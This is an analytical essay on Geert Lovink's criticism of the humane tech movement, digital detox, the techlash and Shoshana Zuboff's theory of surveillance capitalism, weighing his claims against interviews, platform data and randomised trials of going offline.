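# Geert Lovink's critique of humane tech, the techlash and surveillance capitalism

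## Who is Geert Lovink, and what is he arguing against?

Geert Lovink is a Dutch media theorist, internet critic and activist who has written about online culture since the 1990s. He founded the Institute of Network Cultures, a small research centre in Amsterdam. His books *Sad by Design* (2019) and *Stuck on the Platform* (2022) are about platforms, the large, centrally owned services, such as Facebook or YouTube, that users must go through to reach one another. Lovink thinks these services do serious harm, but much of his argument is with other critics who agree. He thinks the popular remedies end in moral judgment or self-help and leave the platforms in place.

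### Career and books

Lovink has a background in the Amsterdam squatting movement and coined the term "tactical media" for quick, cheap activist use of whatever equipment is at hand, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Art in Permacrisis #11* (2026). The institute's *Biography* states that he studied political science, co-founded Digital City, a free community network in Amsterdam, and started the mailing list nettime with Pit Schultz in 1995. In 2004 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences appointed him research professor, and he set up the institute there.

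These projects are based on the idea that people should build the media they want to use. Lovink told Wijhenke (2026), in *Geert Lovink blikt terug op ruim twintig jaar netwerkcultuur*, that his circle had always believed in change from below, through its own software and networks, and never in think tanks and lobbying. He added that it had perhaps also believed naively in the user. It expected people to tire of Facebook and Google, but the opposite happened.

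In 2011, Lovink and Korinna Patelis of the Cyprus University of Technology called for a network of artists, scholars, activists and programmers. In *Unlike Us*, they proposed that it analyse the dominant platforms and spread decentralised software that could replace them. They wanted to go beyond a "culture of complaint" about lost privacy, and they warned against romantic ideas of a harmonious life offline. Friendster had already faded and Myspace was dying, and they thought Facebook's disappearance was "only a masterpiece of software away", even though it claimed 700 million users.

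By 2018 Lovink no longer expected users to leave platforms easily. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Distraction and its Discontents* (2018), an essay that became a chapter of *Sad by Design*, he wrote that events had disproved the old certainty that users move in swarms from one platform to the next. The book is about why they stay. In it, Lovink complains of a depoliticised internet studies that produces neither radical critique nor a search for alternatives. In the 2019 introduction he proposes first understanding the psychology of platforms, then designing replacements and rules. He also warns that an analysis of political economy will not be enough, a shift in emphasis from the 2011 call, which named political economy as the missing subject.

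Three years later, Lovink published *Stuck on the Platform: Reclaiming the Internet*, about people who had grown sick of video calls and endless scrolling but still could not get away. The book promises to move from diagnosis to platform alternatives. *Platform Brutality* followed in 2025.

Lovink reached compulsory retirement on 1 September 2026, and the Institute of Network Cultures (INC) left the university at the same time. In April, he had told nettime subscribers to expect the institute to have no money, staff or office from that date (Lovink, 2026, *recent INC postings*). It was still publishing new essays in December.

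### The critics he criticises

Humane tech is the movement, led by former technology employees, to redesign products so that they respect users' attention and wellbeing. Its most prominent figure is Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist. In 2013 he circulated a slide presentation at Google to urge colleagues to distract people less. He and James Williams, who also worked at Google, later campaigned under the slogan "time well spent", and in 2018 Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology.

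Harris starts from the business model. A company that lives on advertising earns more the longer people look, so its engineers test many variations and keep whatever holds attention, such as autoplay, endless feeds, red notification badges and rewards that arrive at unpredictable moments. This can harm users even if nobody intends it to. The center wanted companies to judge a product by whether it helps people do what they meant to do. It also sought pressure from lawmakers and gave individuals tips such as switching off most notifications. In its strongest form, the argument is that willpower is a poor defence against teams of engineers who measure every response, so the duty to change falls on the product's designers.

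Lovink agrees with more of this than his tone suggests. He told Wijhenke that critics should look beyond individual responsibility to the design of platforms, and that the mechanisms that feed addiction, such as likes and followers, have to go. Harris could agree with both points, but the two differ on who will bring about the change. Lovink does not expect repentant insiders or their former employers to do it.

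The techlash is the turn of press, public and politicians against large technology companies from about 2017. *The Economist* had used the word in 2013 to predict such a revolt. The aftermath of the 2016 US presidential election largely set it off. Facebook disclosed that Russian operators had bought advertisements and run pages on its service to reach American voters, and former executives began to denounce products they had helped to build. Then, in March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. Supporters of regulation argued, with good reason, that a few firms hold power over speech, commerce and elections that no voter gave them, and that democracies have curbed overly powerful industries before. The most ambitious book of the techlash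 set out Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, an economy that turns records of human behaviour into predictions for sale.

A digital detox is a deliberate period away from devices or social media, meant to restore attention or mood. It may last an evening or a summer. It appeals to people because they can start one without a new law or a company's consent, and judge the result by how they feel. In his Institute of Network Cultures essay, Lovink reports that students taught by the Dutch writer Hans Schnitzler found their withdrawal symptoms liberating and discovered that they enjoyed crossing a park without taking pictures for Instagram.

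Lovink does not deny such experiences, but he objects in the same essay that critical analyses often end in unintended moral judgment. He would rather ask why so many people came to social media in the first place.

### Sadness in the interface

Part of Lovink's answer is that identifiable features of platform software make users sad. He makes this argument in the book's title essay, first published in Eurozine as *Sad by Design* (2019). The sadness he means is small and comes at the end of a session of swiping, comparing and waiting, when the user briefly notices the gap between their profile and their life. He calls this a flash that opens up the possibility of reflection, but then another message comes in. Unlike melancholics in the older European sense, who had withdrawn from company and had time to brood, Lovink's users are sad among other people and have no time to brood.

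His clearest example is the pair of ticks that WhatsApp, the messaging app, shows beside a sent message. Two grey ticks mean that the message has reached the other person's phone, and two blue ticks mean that the other person has opened it. While the ticks are grey, a lack of reply may just mean that the recipient hasn't seen the message. Once they turn blue, the sender knows that the recipient has read it without answering, and has to guess why.

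Even grey ticks leave senders guessing. WhatsApp published a list of reasons why a message might not have arrived, which Lovink says was a response to rising anxiety. The recipient's phone may be off, or they may be asleep in another time zone or have a poor connection. The list was meant to reassure people, but it also includes the worst possibility, that the recipient has blocked them. The sender opens the app again to check, while the recipient learns to read messages in airplane mode so that the ticks don't turn blue. Lovink describes jealousy and rifts between lovers who would rather not have had the information. Users can switch the blue ticks off, but WhatsApp then hides other people's from them too, so both sides have to guess from the grey ticks again.

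Most people who have used WhatsApp will recognise some of this. The ticks are evidence that a feature can predictably cause anxiety, but not that the company included it for that purpose. Lovink cites advice sites and users' remarks, but no engineer or internal document showing that WhatsApp wanted its users to fret. Yet elsewhere in the Eurozine essay he does claim intent, describing burn-out among YouTube's star performers as a collapse that developers coded in under the eyes of senior engineers. In the same essay he tells readers to get off the "determinist merry-go-round" that ends in blaming Silicon Valley for their misery, and he does not resolve the conflict between these two positions.

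Snapchat's streaks are better evidence of intent. The photo-messaging app puts a fire emoji beside a friend's name once the two users have sent each other pictures for at least two days in a row. If either misses a day, they lose the streak, along with what may be months of proof of their friendship. This makes it harder for the teenagers who use the app most to spend a few days offline. It is clear from the rule, even without a memo, that the feature rewards daily use.

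Lovink, at least in this essay, distinguishes sadness from depression, burn-out and suicide. Everyone can be called sad, he writes, but not everyone is depressed. The distinction matters to his politics because if users are ordinary people in a badly made environment, rather than patients, the remedy belongs to whoever can remake that environment, not to doctors and therapists. He told Wijhenke that he had always tried to avoid the medical term "addiction" because "we are not ill" (*wij zijn niet ziek*).

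Lovink has not kept to the distinction. In the 2018 essay on distraction, he already describes depression as "a general condition". In *Sad by Design*, a 2025 interview with Sudewo that shares the book's title, he called the brief dip a "mini-depression". In July 2026 he told Çolak (2026), in *Beyond the Platform*, that the architecture of following, liking and swiping had intensified a "growing depression and melancholy", then, in the same answer, rejected the medicalisation of the whole debate. His use of clinical terms while rejecting a clinical approach makes it harder to say what he has observed.

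Lovink studies culture through what he calls "digital hermeneutics", interpreting tweets, novels, dating-app conversations and app settings as scholars interpret texts. The book's introduction draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that the study of a culture begins with interpreting what its members think they are doing. This is a respectable method, and it can show how a blue tick comes to mean rejection, but not how many people feel rejected, how badly, or whether they would have felt better with a different app. Lovink therefore overreaches when he calls the evidence for designed sadness "overwhelming" and the feeling itself the default state of "the online billions".

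The complaint is unlikely to trouble him. He told Çolak that social scientists "with their data and methods" are to be avoided, though a year earlier he had told Sudewo he was glad of "solid sociological studies" for an essay on loneliness. *Distracted Present, Golden Past?* (Paasonen, 2021) questions the mood of the whole genre, placing Lovink in a line of writers who see the networked present as marked by loss and decline. Lovink himself is modest about what the book can do. He told Huber in a 2019 podcast, *Sad by Design*, that it tries to be a witness, and that anyone who took it as the starting point for a political strategy would get nowhere.

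### Knowing and carrying on

Lovink's other premise is that telling people what an app does to them, through features such as the ticks and the streaks, no longer leads them to stop using it or demand a better one. He takes this idea from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. In his 2016 e-flux essay *On the Social Media Ideology*, Lovink applied to social media the sentence "They know what they do, but they do it anyway".

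The formula responds to the classic Marxist account, in which ideology works because people do not understand what they are taking part in, so a critic can free them by showing them. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk answered that modern people are cynics who see the distance between the official story and reality but go along with the story anyway. Žižek's *Cynicism as a Form of Ideology* concludes that exposing the official story is then futile, since nobody sincerely believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Slavoj Žižek* gives the example of people who know very well what Michael Moore calls the "awful truth" but act as if they did not. Žižek goes further than Sloterdijk and argues that the illusion that matters is in what people do, not in what they believe. On this view, a user who mocks Facebook while scrolling through it is as much inside the ideology as one who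 admires it.

Lovink was imprecise on this point when he described the condition to Sudewo as "Zizek's false consciousness", a model that Žižek thinks is out of date. The slip matters because if users suffered from false beliefs, exposure would be the right treatment.

Lovink thinks the scandals of 2016 to 2018 confirm his premise that awareness does not bring change. In the part of the introduction that his publisher, Pluto Press, put online, he writes that whistles get blown and data gets leaked, "yet nothing changes", and he points to the quick return to normal after Cambridge Analytica. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Overcoming Internet Disillusionment* (2017) has an earlier version of the idea, in which enlightenment brings depression instead of liberation. This connects to his other premise, about sadness, since people who understand their situation and see no way out of it have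 one more reason to be sad. He told Sudewo more bluntly that he is "not a fan of more awareness", because there is enough of it already. *The post-politics of public-private security governance* (2020), a scholarly article on the history of public complaints about Facebook, also uses Žižek to interpret the episode, and counts cynicism among the dynamics that keep such protests from challenging the prevailing order.

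Lovink contradicts himself about how much users know. He told Wijhenke in June 2026 that more people were only now seeing that social media had silted up and stopped working, and that this was a new insight for millions of Dutch people. This conflicts with his claim that users knew it all along.

There is also a simpler explanation than cynicism for why people stay on a service when they know what it does. Someone whose friends, clients and football club all use it would lose touch with them by leaving alone. Lovink makes this point in the 2017 essay, where users unfriend and unfollow but cannot delete their accounts because that would be "social suicide". On this account, exposing what platforms do fails because each person would have to leave separately, and the same knowledge might be enough if they could all leave together.

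## Why does he reject insiders' confessions, digital detox and "time well spent"?

Lovink rejects all three because each leaves the user to deal with the platform alone. He sets out the argument in "Distraction and its Discontents", the third chapter of *Sad by Design*. In the book's introduction, he also cites Google, which in 2018 began offering to help people use its products less.

### From confession to self-help

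The chapter opens with former Facebook employees who criticized their own work in late 2017. Sean Parker, the company's first president, described the site as a "social-validation feedback loop" that exploits a vulnerability in human psychology. Justin Rosenstein, co-inventor of the "like" button, compared Snapchat to heroin. Leah Pearlman, who had worked on the button with him, had also become disillusioned with it. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former executive, thought social media was tearing society apart and advised people to take a "hard break".

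Lovink writes that anyone would feel betrayed after reading insiders' confessions, but he thinks the feeling achieves nothing. Readers find their suspicions confirmed and grow cynical. Once a trick is widely known, it starts to lose its effect, and marketing departments look for the next one. Critics angry about the manipulation find their work turned into detox advice in "self-mastery courses". People confess their distraction as if at an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, while the platform carries on as before. Lovink asks whether anyone should be satisfied with a 10% cut in time spent on devices, and how long the effect lasts.

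The insiders' own precautions fit this pattern. According to the *Guardian* article Lovink cites, Rosenstein had asked an assistant to set up parental controls on his phone to stop him downloading apps, and Pearlman had hired someone to look after her Facebook page. Lovink writes of an "offline elite" that leaves its online presence to personal assistants, while everyone else juggles several jobs and long commutes and cannot manage without constant access. Staying away has drawbacks even for people who choose it. Caroline Nevejan, Amsterdam's chief science officer, told him that she had missed a neighbour's funeral because it was announced on Facebook, which she does not check. She accepts this, but someone whose employer sends out shifts through WhatsApp has less choice.

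Lovink is persuasive about who is able to switch off, but less so about the effects of detox, since he has no evidence that people who try it would otherwise have organised against Facebook. He also undervalues the confessions. He has little proof that companies intended the sadness he says is designed, and Parker supplied some when he said that Facebook's creators had understood what they were doing and done it anyway. Parker's testimony is limited because he stepped down as president in 2005, four years before the "like" button appeared. But a court or a parliament can use a statement like that, regardless of how its readers use their phones.

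Lovink calls this mood "techno-repentance" in the book's first chapter. He writes that after decades of uncritical support for their own "addictive monopolies-in-the-making", enlightened Americans in the industry are asking how to bring back the decentralised web, and their answer is to write more code. He contrasts this with European plans for public infrastructure. The jibe is less fair because he shared that hope himself in his 2011 call with Patelis.

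### The addiction metaphor

Lovink wants critics to avoid any solution based on the addiction metaphor, which describes heavy social media use as a dependency and users as patients. He thinks the real problem is "our collective inability to enforce change", not a lack of will power.

In the book's notes, he argues that if entire societies are addicted, the word "addicted" no longer distinguishes some people from others, and he suggests "stickiness" as a possible replacement. He also cites the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who argues that technology is neither a drug nor a mental illness. But he does not rely on Ferguson's argument, and dismisses the whole dispute as "stats wars" among psychologists.

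Lovink also has a historical reason. The German media theorist Petra Löffler found that the early labour movement claimed distraction as a right, because workers needed entertainment to make up for repetitive factory work. On that view, a tired worker who watches videos on the bus home is doing nothing wrong. Lovink would rather count on boredom than police "digital daydreaming". He expects Silicon Valley to lose its war on attention eventually, though he admits it has not yet.

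Lovink still uses the addiction metaphor himself. In the same chapter he writes of "our addictions" and calls dopamine the metaphor of the age. The book's title is partly modelled on *Addiction by Design*, Natasha Dow Schüll's study of slot machines in Las Vegas. Schüll traces gamblers' compulsion to the way the industry builds its machines, which shows that talk of addiction need not blame the user. Evidence that nicotine is addictive weakened tobacco companies' defence that smokers had chosen freely, and it helped lawyers and governments act against them. Lawyers now suing social media companies use the word "addiction" in the same way. So although the metaphor can encourage medical treatment, as Lovink fears, it can also support the kind of enforcement he says is missing.

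Lovink's doubt that medicine has much to offer yet is better supported. *Interventions for Digital Addiction*, an umbrella review of earlier meta-analyses, reports that self-control training lowered internet addiction scores by 2.62 standard deviations. That would be an enormous effect, but it comes from only five studies, with signs of publication bias. The reviewers rated this evidence as weak, along with the evidence for reality therapy, which came from two trials. Some people may still need treatment, and Lovink has little to say to them.

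### Google and peak data

In May 2018 Google presented a version of Android, its phone operating system, with features to help people use their phones less. A dashboard would show how often they opened each app and how long they used it. They could set themselves limits, and the phone would go quiet at bedtime. YouTube, which Google owns, gained a reminder to take a break. The campaign's slogan was "Great technology should improve life, not distract from it."

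Lovink explains this turn with the idea of "peak data". Like peak oil, it is the theoretical point at which extraction reaches its maximum rate. In his account, the internet giants by then already know everything about a user, and more details make the whole collection less valuable. Profiles fill up with rubbish until "everyone will become a suspect—or no one". He thinks Google sees this danger and collects less data to protect what it already has.

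Google then presents this rescue as concern for users' wellbeing. Lovink calls the move "backlash by design", meaning that a company builds the answer to discontent into its product before users revolt. He describes it in terms borrowed from Hegel, in which a company would normally impose something, users would resist, and the conflict would end in a synthesis, or settlement. Google skips the resistance and builds in a settlement on its own terms.

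Lovink gives no measurement for peak data. His only evidence is that the research firm Gartner dropped big data from its "hype cycle" in 2015. That chart tracks expectations about new technologies, not the value of data, and a technology can also be dropped from it because it has become ordinary.

The theory is right that extra data usually brings diminishing returns, but the idea that more data does harm is doubtful. In a simple random sample, for example, a pollster needs four times as many people to halve the margin of error. Each extra answer still helps a little. More data would do harm only if it were misleading in a way that Google could not detect and filter out, and Lovink does not show that this was happening.

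Later events count against him. The revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, most of it from advertising, rose from about $137 billion in 2018 to $350 billion in 2024. AI developers have also found a new use for old posts. Reddit disclosed in 2024 that it had signed contracts worth $203 million to license its users' conversations and other data, and in 2025 Meta began training its models on public posts by adults in the European Union. This demand shows that data which has lost its value for one purpose can gain value for another, which the comparison with oil leaves out. It does not prove that advertising profiles are still improving, because training a language model does not require accurate profiles of individual people.

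Backlash by design is the better idea, and it does not depend on peak data. With its new tools, Google was responding to a backlash that had already begun. By May 2018, the insiders had confessed, Cambridge Analytica was in the news, and Mark Zuckerberg had promised that time on Facebook would be "time well spent". This is a problem for Lovink's version, in which the company acted before any revolt and on a "strictly internal initiative". Harris and Williams could reasonably claim some of the credit for the tools, but the gain was modest, because the tools left users to set the limits and did not change how the apps compete for attention.

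Limits of this kind are easy to ignore. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested the Screen Time limits on mobile phones, and about half the participants who used them said they had overridden their own settings around 50% of the time. Yet more than 70% rated Downtime, which restricts the phone for set hours, as at least moderately effective. Apps from other developers can be stricter. One Sec makes users pause for a breath before an app opens, and *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* cites a field study in which it significantly reduced Instagram use. Self-control tools can therefore work, but the companies that profit from attention have little reason to offer the most effective ones.

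Lovink mocks "time well spent" but treats it here only as a slogan. He asks why time-well-spent technology should help people switch off, and cites an article by Simone Stolzoff on how the movement lost its meaning. He does not mention Tristan Harris in the introduction, the chapter on distraction or the bibliography. He does acknowledge James Williams, a founder of the movement. Lovink's best-known phrase, the title *Sad by Design*, is partly borrowed from "distraction by design", which he attributes to Williams.

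### Rasch against Dieter

Two of Lovink's colleagues disagree about detox in the chapter. Miriam Rasch, a Dutch media philosopher who worked with him at the institute, told him that detox, such as a walk in the woods without a phone, relieves stress for a while but doesn't address the causes of distraction and burn-out. She draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who argues that power now works through the psyche, by getting people to discipline and improve themselves. In Rasch's view, companies profit twice, first by selling distraction and then, when people protest, by selling a cure that sends them back to work more productive.

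Michael Dieter, a media scholar at the University of Warwick, thinks it is too easy to condemn digital detox retreats as a neoliberal ruse. People often react strongly to even a short disconnection, which he takes as a sign that they need collective practices and a different environment rather than being left to fight distraction alone. He would treat retreats as experiments and warns against pure abstinence because it can strengthen the habits people want to lose.

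Rasch's suspicion about productivity has some support. The McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that Adrian Ward, a co-author of the best-known recent trial of going offline, suggested employers might offer blocking apps to make their staff happier and more productive. But Ward also thought workers should have a choice, and perhaps a vote. Employees' relief can be real even if their employer benefits, and a workplace that votes to go offline together is close to what Dieter has in mind.

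Rasch's remedy is more individual than Lovink's. She wants people to stop chasing whatever distracts them and to ask what in the world calls "my attention", with the stress on "my". This is a form of awareness, and Lovink has said there is already enough awareness. Although Dieter defends the retreats and Rasch attacks them, Dieter is closer to Lovink's demand for collective action. Lovink does not choose between the two. He ends the chapter by asking how people can together escape from a calculated life, but he does not say who would force the platforms to change or what they would have to do.

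### Trials of going offline

Lovink asked how long the benefits of a detox last, and researchers now have a partial answer. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. They asked half of them to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks with an app called Freedom. These participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. The other half served as a comparison group for the first two weeks, then blocked access for two weeks themselves.

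In the group that started first, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Their mental health score rose from 4.58 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale, while the waiting group's rose by only 0.04 points. When the researchers pooled both groups, the before-and-after improvement was 0.56 standard deviations for mental health, 0.45 for wellbeing and 0.23 for sustained attention. They measured attention with a task in which people press a key when they see a city but not a mountain. Participants also reported spending more time on offline activities, such as meeting people, exercising and being in nature.

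Two weeks after the block ended, screen time in the first group had risen back to 265 minutes, reversing about two thirds of the reduction. But wellbeing and mental health were still better than at the start.

These numbers warrant caution. Only 119 people, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, although 83% had said at the start that they were motivated to use their phones less. The main analysis counted people whether or not they complied, but left out the third who did not complete all the surveys. Participants knew what the study was about, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Such expectations matter less for the attention task, where the improvement was smallest. Castelo and colleagues point out that the effect on depression symptoms was larger than that of antidepressants, but warn that the samples and treatments are very different.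 Drug trials also usually compare a medicine with a placebo, which this trial did not have.

The benefit looks smaller across several trials. In *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. After a correction for publication bias, cutting down on social media or giving it up reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who cut down ended up with fewer symptoms than about 60% of those who did not. Results differed between trials by more than chance would explain, and some experiments found no significant benefit. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, young adults who were heavy users cut back without significant gains in self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional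 wellbeing.

Moderation may work better than abstinence, as Dieter suspected. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them an hour less each day. Both groups improved, but four months later the effects were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, which people tend to estimate badly.

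So detox helps many people a little, and Lovink is wrong if he means that it does nothing. But these trials change only one person's access, while the platform keeps its advertising and data collection, and the person's friends still use it. Even if a trial measures how much detox helps individuals, society still has to decide what to do about the platform. The trials also cannot show what would happen if a whole school or town cut down together, when nobody would miss a funeral notice by staying away.

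None of these trials tested Lovink's stronger claim, that self-help becomes "part of the problem". For that to be true, detox would have to use up energy that people might otherwise put into politics. The opposite is just as plausible, since someone who gets back two hours a day has more time to go to meetings. Lovink told Sudewo that it is useless to begin by deleting accounts, because isolation is worse, and that people should first build and join groups. But participants who blocked the internet reported feeling more socially connected, though they could still call and text their friends.

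### Humane tech's reply

Harris and his allies can answer that they have gone beyond self-help and taken their case to lawmakers. Loeb, in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, a review of the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, calls its cast "remorseful insiders" but notes that the film shows Harris testifying before the US Senate. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* defends the film against a critic who thought it mentioned regulation only in passing. When so many people who built these products argue for regulation, they undermine the story Silicon Valley has long told about itself.

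The Center for Humane Technology has since moved from the attention economy to AI and become involved in lawsuits. It advised the lawyers of Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. Later that year the center gave technical help in a lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, brought against OpenAI over his death. The center argues that the law should treat AI systems as products, so that companies are liable for harmful designs. Because this work tries to enforce change rather than teach mindfulness, Lovink's criticism fits it much less well than it fits the slogan of 2018.

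Lovink and the humane technologists also share some ideas about remedies. He told Sudewo that texting and email prove communication systems can be "functional, neutral and rational", and he blamed much of the trouble on the lack of a plain subscription model that would let people pay with money instead of giving up their data and attention. Ward has also suggested subscriptions. When asked for one piece of practical advice, Lovink began with "Turn your phone into a tool", which is similar to the center's tips, and then told people to organise.

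They still disagree about who should own the platforms. A successful lawsuit can make a company pay for a dangerous design and perhaps remove it, but the company keeps the network and the data. Lovink wants users to leave together for services that neither corporations nor states own. He told Sudewo that legislation cannot change platforms because judges have no "hacker army" to enforce their will.

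## What does he say about the techlash and Shoshana Zuboff?

Lovink's doubts about legislation are part of a wider complaint that the techlash produced plenty of evidence against the platforms but hardly changed them. He says little about Zuboff, who wrote the techlash's most ambitious book, and he borrows from her more than he criticises her.

### Scandals without consequences

In the introduction to *Sad by Design*, Lovink writes that social media controversies have reached the mainstream media, yet "the fallout has been zero". He compares the scandals to Kafka's autumn path, which is covered with leaves again as soon as it is cleared. In the acknowledgements, he says that resistance and alternatives were "all but absent" outside the alt-right while the debate went mainstream. In his view, critics were in no position to organise either one because public intellectuals play no significant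 role on the internet.

He also faults critics for portraying users as victims of Silicon Valley, which "turns out not to be convincing", presumably because people who enjoy Instagram and know roughly what it does with their data do not feel like victims. Lovink would rather drop the "judgment from on high" and take an "amoral approach" to heavy users, whom he calls "lost souls like us". This follows from the essay on distraction, where he admits that critical analyses often end in unintended moral judgment.

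Lovink (2022), in *In der Plattformfalle*, the German translation of *Stuck on the Platform*, counts his own books among the many that come too late to make a difference. He takes as a motto the American writer bell hooks's warning that critics who only name problems take away hope and end up strengthening the dominant culture. He still moralises, even when he says he wants to avoid it. When de Angelis (2026), in *Interview with Geert Lovink about Platform Brutality*, asked how activists in Gaza should use the platforms, Lovink began with "Let's not be moralistic", but in the same answer he called his own generation's acceptance of real-name profiles a "collective sin".

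Facebook's figures support much of what he says about Cambridge Analytica. The company reported 1.45 billion daily users in March 2018, the month of the scandal, and 1.52 billion in December. In Europe, daily users fell from 282 million to 278 million by September, then returned to 282 million by the end of the year.

Lovink is less convincing when he puts this down to "overwhelming indifference". In a Pew Research Center survey in mid-2018, 42% of American adults who used Facebook said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. These people reacted individually, and most seem to have come back. Their behavior fits Lovink's case for collective action better than indifference would.

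In *Stuck on the Platform*, Lovink writes that "the evidence against the platform is there, the change is not". He no longer objects to the number of critical books, only to their limited impact and the lack of a political roadmap for changing the internet's architecture. Similarly, he writes, discontent grew during the pandemic and then dissipated.

He tests this complaint on two memoirs by women who worked in the industry. In *Uncanny Valley*, Anna Wiener describes her time at Silicon Valley startups without naming the companies, which he finds surprisingly well behaved. In *Abolish Silicon Valley*, Wendy Liu makes more explicit demands and asks how people could develop technology without a multinational corporation. Lovink approves of the aim but wonders why generation after generation adopted the startup model without even thinking of resisting it. In his view, neither book helps to dismantle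 the system.

The new introduction is also in tension with his earlier attack on self-help. He had mocked people who confess their distraction as if at an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, but now he opens with the first of its twelve steps, the admission of powerlessness. He also writes that "awareness needs to spread", although three years later he told Sudewo that there was enough of it already. In *Where's the Vibe?*, Kolpinets treats *Stuck on the Platform* as an example of outdated, dystopian cultural criticism.

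### From search records to behaviour

Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in English in January 2019, three months after Lovink finished *Sad by Design*. As she explains in Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, she starts from the familiar idea that capitalism evolves by turning things outside the market into goods for sale. The historian Karl Polanyi described in 1944 how this had happened to land, labour and money. Zuboff argues that it is now happening to private human experience.

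Her main example is Google. When people use a search engine, they leave a record of what they typed, how they spelled it and which result they clicked. Google at first used these records to improve the search engine, which benefited users. After the dotcom crash of 2000, with investors pressing for profits, it also began using them to predict which advertisements a person would click. Zuboff calls data used this way behavioural surplus, meaning data beyond what a company needs to provide or improve its service. For example, a misspelled search for running shoes can help Google correct the next person's spelling, but it becomes surplus when Google uses it to guess who is about to buy shoes.

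The company then turns the surplus into prediction products, estimates of what someone will do. A simplified ad auction shows why these are worth money. Suppose one shop offers Google $1 per click and another $3, but Google predicts that a user will click the first shop's ad 2% of the time and the second's 0.5%. Showing the first ad earns Google 2 cents on average and the second 1.5 cents, so the lower bid wins. Better predictions therefore raise revenue even if Google shows no more ads. The advertisers are the customers, while users, in FIfF's summary of the theory, are the source of a free raw material.

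Competition then drives companies to collect more data, and more kinds of it, from phones, cars, homes and bodies. Eventually, Zuboff argues, they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. In the game Pokémon Go, for example, businesses paid to become places players would walk to in search of virtual creatures. HIIG's *Packaging and scholarship* (2020) summarises a lecture she gave in Berlin in November 2019, in which she foresaw the "remote control" of human beings.

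This last step is the weakest part of the theory. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether their friends' moods would affect their own. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words, but the largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment shows that Facebook was willing to manipulate users without telling them, but not that it could control them. Small effects can still matter across billions of people, and one might decide a close election. Zuboff's account of how companies take data and sell predictions would hold even if their power to change behaviour were modest.

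Zuboff wants a legal remedy. Individuals cannot realistically opt out by themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023). The article reports that she wants a "right to sanctuary", a place where nobody can monitor them. She hoped that the European Union's two new digital laws would be stepping stones. She opens *Caveat Usor* with an example of what a public body can do. In 2011 the Spanish data protection agency took up the claims of 90 citizens who wanted Google to stop linking to old information about them, and in 2014 the EU's highest court recognised their right to ask for this. She blames American politics for the lack of similar protection, writing in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down".

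### Lovink's few sentences on Zuboff

Lovink first treats Zuboff as a rival he envies. In *Principles of Stacktivism* (Lovink, 2020), an essay about activism aimed at the whole of internet infrastructure, he asks "where are the European antidotes to Bratton or Zuboff?" Most of the essay is about Benjamin Bratton, an American design theorist who describes the world's computing as one planetary structure. Lovink complains that Europe "tragically fails" to produce reference texts of this kind. The word "antidotes" suggests he wants an answer to Zuboff, but he does not say what he thinks is wrong with her work. Later in the essay, he uses "surveillance capitalism" as an ordinary term of his own.

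In *Stuck on the Platform*, Lovink welcomes Zuboff as part of an improvement in internet criticism. A decade earlier, he writes, the leading internet critics were mostly older white men in the United States. Then women came forward, including Zuboff and AI ethics researchers such as Kate Crawford and Safiya Noble. He adds that Americans still dominate the market for paperbacks that reduce everything to a single idea. That description may well remind readers of surveillance capitalism, although he does not say he means Zuboff's book.

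The harshest criticism in the introduction comes from Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology. Lovink reports that Vinsel accuses Zuboff and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* of "critihype", meaning criticism that takes companies' boasts about their products at face value and turns them into horror stories. Vinsel thinks such works "overstate the abilities of social media firms to directly influence our thoughts" and offer almost no evidence.

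Lovink says that Vinsel takes his own argument a step further, which sounds like approval. But two sentences later Lovink cites "ever-growing evidence" of manipulation that results in "behavioral modifications", and he has already described the proof as overwhelming. He cannot agree with Vinsel that the evidence is close to zero and also treat the matter as settled. On this point he sides with Zuboff, and Vinsel's objection applies to him too.

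Lovink also uses Zuboff's vocabulary without naming her. A little later in the introduction, he asks how anyone will ever break the cynical loop of extraction, prediction and modification, and how to stop companies treating human experience as free raw material. The three terms are the stages of Zuboff's theory, in order, and the last phrase comes from her definition of surveillance capitalism. He lists her book in the bibliography but does not examine the theory he relies on.

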